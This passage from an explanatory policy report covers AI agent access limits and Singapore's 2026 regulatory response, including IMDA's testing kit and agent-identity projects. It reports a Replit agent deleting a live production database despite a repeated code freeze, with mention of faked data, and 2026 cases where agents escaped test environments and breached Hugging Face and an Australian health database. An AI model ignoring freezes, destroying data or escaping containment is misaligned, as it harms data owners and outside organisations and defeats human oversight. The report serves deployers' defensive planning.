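Separate databases are the most practical of these measures because they let the agent keep working. They are an ordinary use of least privilege, since building an app doesn't require permission to delete real customers' records. SaaStr agrees that the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze.

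According to Replit's current documentation, the published app uses the production database while the editor uses the development one, so later development work doesn't directly modify live data. But once someone publishes the app, the agent's code runs on the live database, and a fault in that code could delete records. Publication is therefore a good point to require human approval.

Backups have narrower benefits. Replit offers daily backups, but restoring one returns the database to an earlier state. Recovering anything customers have entered since then requires help from Replit's support staff. Backups also can't help if an agent discloses data.

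The incident is good evidence that a prompt-layer limit can fail even when a user repeats it many times. It can't show how often this happens, since nobody knows how many other freezes Replit's agent followed. Records of such incidents can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, describes the data loss as permanent, but both SaaStr and Fortune report that Lemkin recovered the data. The OECD labels the entry's text as AI-generated.

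### Agents that reached outside systems during tests

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their agents had reached other organisations' systems. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic, Meta and Google reported incidents of their own, according to The Straits Times' *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*. In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health database in June. The agent gained access to public and non-public files, such as statistics on public medical spending, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*. The research firm Transluce said agents had also tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June.

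The agent in the Australian case was experimental, according to Chee, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping a test environment. Neither case was an ordinary business deployment, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent that a shop buys finished and gives three narrow tools would break into another company's systems.

The OpenAI and SaaStr incidents do show that people can believe in a boundary that doesn't exist. OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack anyone, just as SaaStr had not intended Replit's agent to have access to live data. OpenAI also has far more expertise in AI than most deployers. Deployers should therefore test whether an agent can get past its limits, and should not rely on a single limit. For example, if the refund agent escaped its sandbox, it would do less damage with credentials that worked only for the shop's order and payment systems.

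### Singapore's response

Ministers answered questions about these incidents in Parliament on 6 and 7 October. In her written reply, Josephine Teo said the government was studying whether high-risk uses of AI need new safety measures. For essential services and other higher-risk uses, these could include more rigorous testing, tighter controls on deployment and stronger regulatory oversight, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. Teo also said that before deploying an agent in the public service, the government considers which systems and data it can access, what it may do, and what would happen if it took an unintended or unauthorised action. The first part of IMDA's framework covers much the same questions.

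Teo had argued for limiting access a few days earlier, in a Facebook post on 2 October. She wrote that an agent can do harm without bypassing its guardrails, because someone may have given it too much authority or access to tools, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*.

According to Tan, she said in the parliamentary reply that limits should depend on the sensitivity of the data and systems, the agent's autonomy, and the "severity and remediability" of any harm. Remediability is a useful addition to IMDA's idea of reversibility. If the refund agent underpays a customer by S$40, the shop can remedy this by paying the rest, even though the original payment stands. If the agent reveals the customer's address, an apology and some money may not repair the harm. A deployer that considered remediability would worry less about small payments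 and more about disclosures.

The next day, Tan Kiat How told Parliament that government agencies were running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly while the review of existing guidelines continued (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). He said that sector regulators already work with operators of critical information infrastructure to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not". The regulator of a power company or a bank could therefore impose binding limits on its agents before any general law applied to the shop.

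IMDA's testing kit, which followed on 14 October, helps deployers check their existing limits and doesn't set new ones. It has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The tester examines the agent's steps as well as the result. If the refund agent pays a customer the correct S$40 but reads 20 other customers' orders first, it would pass a test of the result alone. The kit also checks which information the agent accessed and whether it kept to its permissions, which should reveal the fault.

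IMDA announced the accreditation of outside testing firms the same day. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific competencies, so a deployer should check that a firm is qualified to test agents like its own.

On 4 November Parliament discussed how to identify agents. Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a national registry through which anyone dealing with an agent could verify its identity and what it has authority to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but did not commit the government to a registry. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), she described three projects already under way:

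- The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, is working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through.
- IMDA and four companies, including Cloudflare and Google, are exploring whether the internet's domain name system could help identify agents across platforms.
- GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that public agencies deploy and the officers responsible for them.

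The financial project could change deployers' limits most directly. If the shop's bank could verify that the refund agent may pay no more than S$100 without approval, it could refuse a payment of S$5,000 even after an attacker had taken over the shop's software. But the bank can check only what the shop has authorised, so it would not catch a limit that the shop had set too high by mistake. Identity checks would not have protected SaaStr's database either, because Replit's agent was the right agent and had the access it used.

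As of early November, the government had not said which uses would count as high-risk, whether any of the stronger safeguards would be compulsory, or whether Singapore needs a national registry. It was still considering whether to change how organisations report AI incidents.

### Why there is no rate of harm for each level of access

Ideally, a deployer would know how much more often agents cause harm with broad access than with narrow access. Calculating this requires knowing how many agents have each level of access and how many of those agents caused harm.

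Incident reports alone can mislead a deployer choosing between broad and narrow access for agents, because the deployer also needs to know how many agents of each kind were in use. Suppose there were 10 known incidents among 10,000 agents with broad access and 2 among 500 agents with narrow access. Broad access would account for five times as many incidents, but the incident rate would be four times as high for narrow access (0.4% compared with 0.1%).

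None of the available data includes both numbers needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic can count tool calls but can't link them to deployments, and it can't always tell a real action from a test. MDDI gave no count of the government's AI systems. Companies publish some results, but often without the numbers needed for a rate. For example, Trust Bank's chief information officer said that complaints had stayed in single digits since the bank began using AI in customer service, according to The Business Times' *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*. That figure would be more informative with the number of conversations and the period it covers, but it still wouldn't include customers who never noticed a mistake.

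Near misses are even harder to count. If the shop's payment system blocks a S$5,000 refund, the attempt appears in the shop's own log and probably nowhere else. Records of these attempts would be valuable because they show what an agent with fewer limits would have done.

An absence of reports is also weak evidence. Teo told Parliament that no government agency had received a report of an attack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. That covers only attacks that someone detected and reported, not mistakes by the agencies' own agents. The reporting channels now under review deal with cyber incidents, according to CNA, so they might also miss an agent that misreads a policy and wrongly denies people benefits.

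Even a complete count could mislead. Deployers may give broad access only to agents that have already proved reliable, which would make broad access look safer than it is, or mainly to agents with the hardest jobs, which would make it look more dangerous. A fair comparison would need agents doing similar work with different permissions. GovTech's registry could make such a comparison possible within the public service if it also recorded each agent's permissions, and if agencies reported both the harm their agents caused and the actions their controls blocked.
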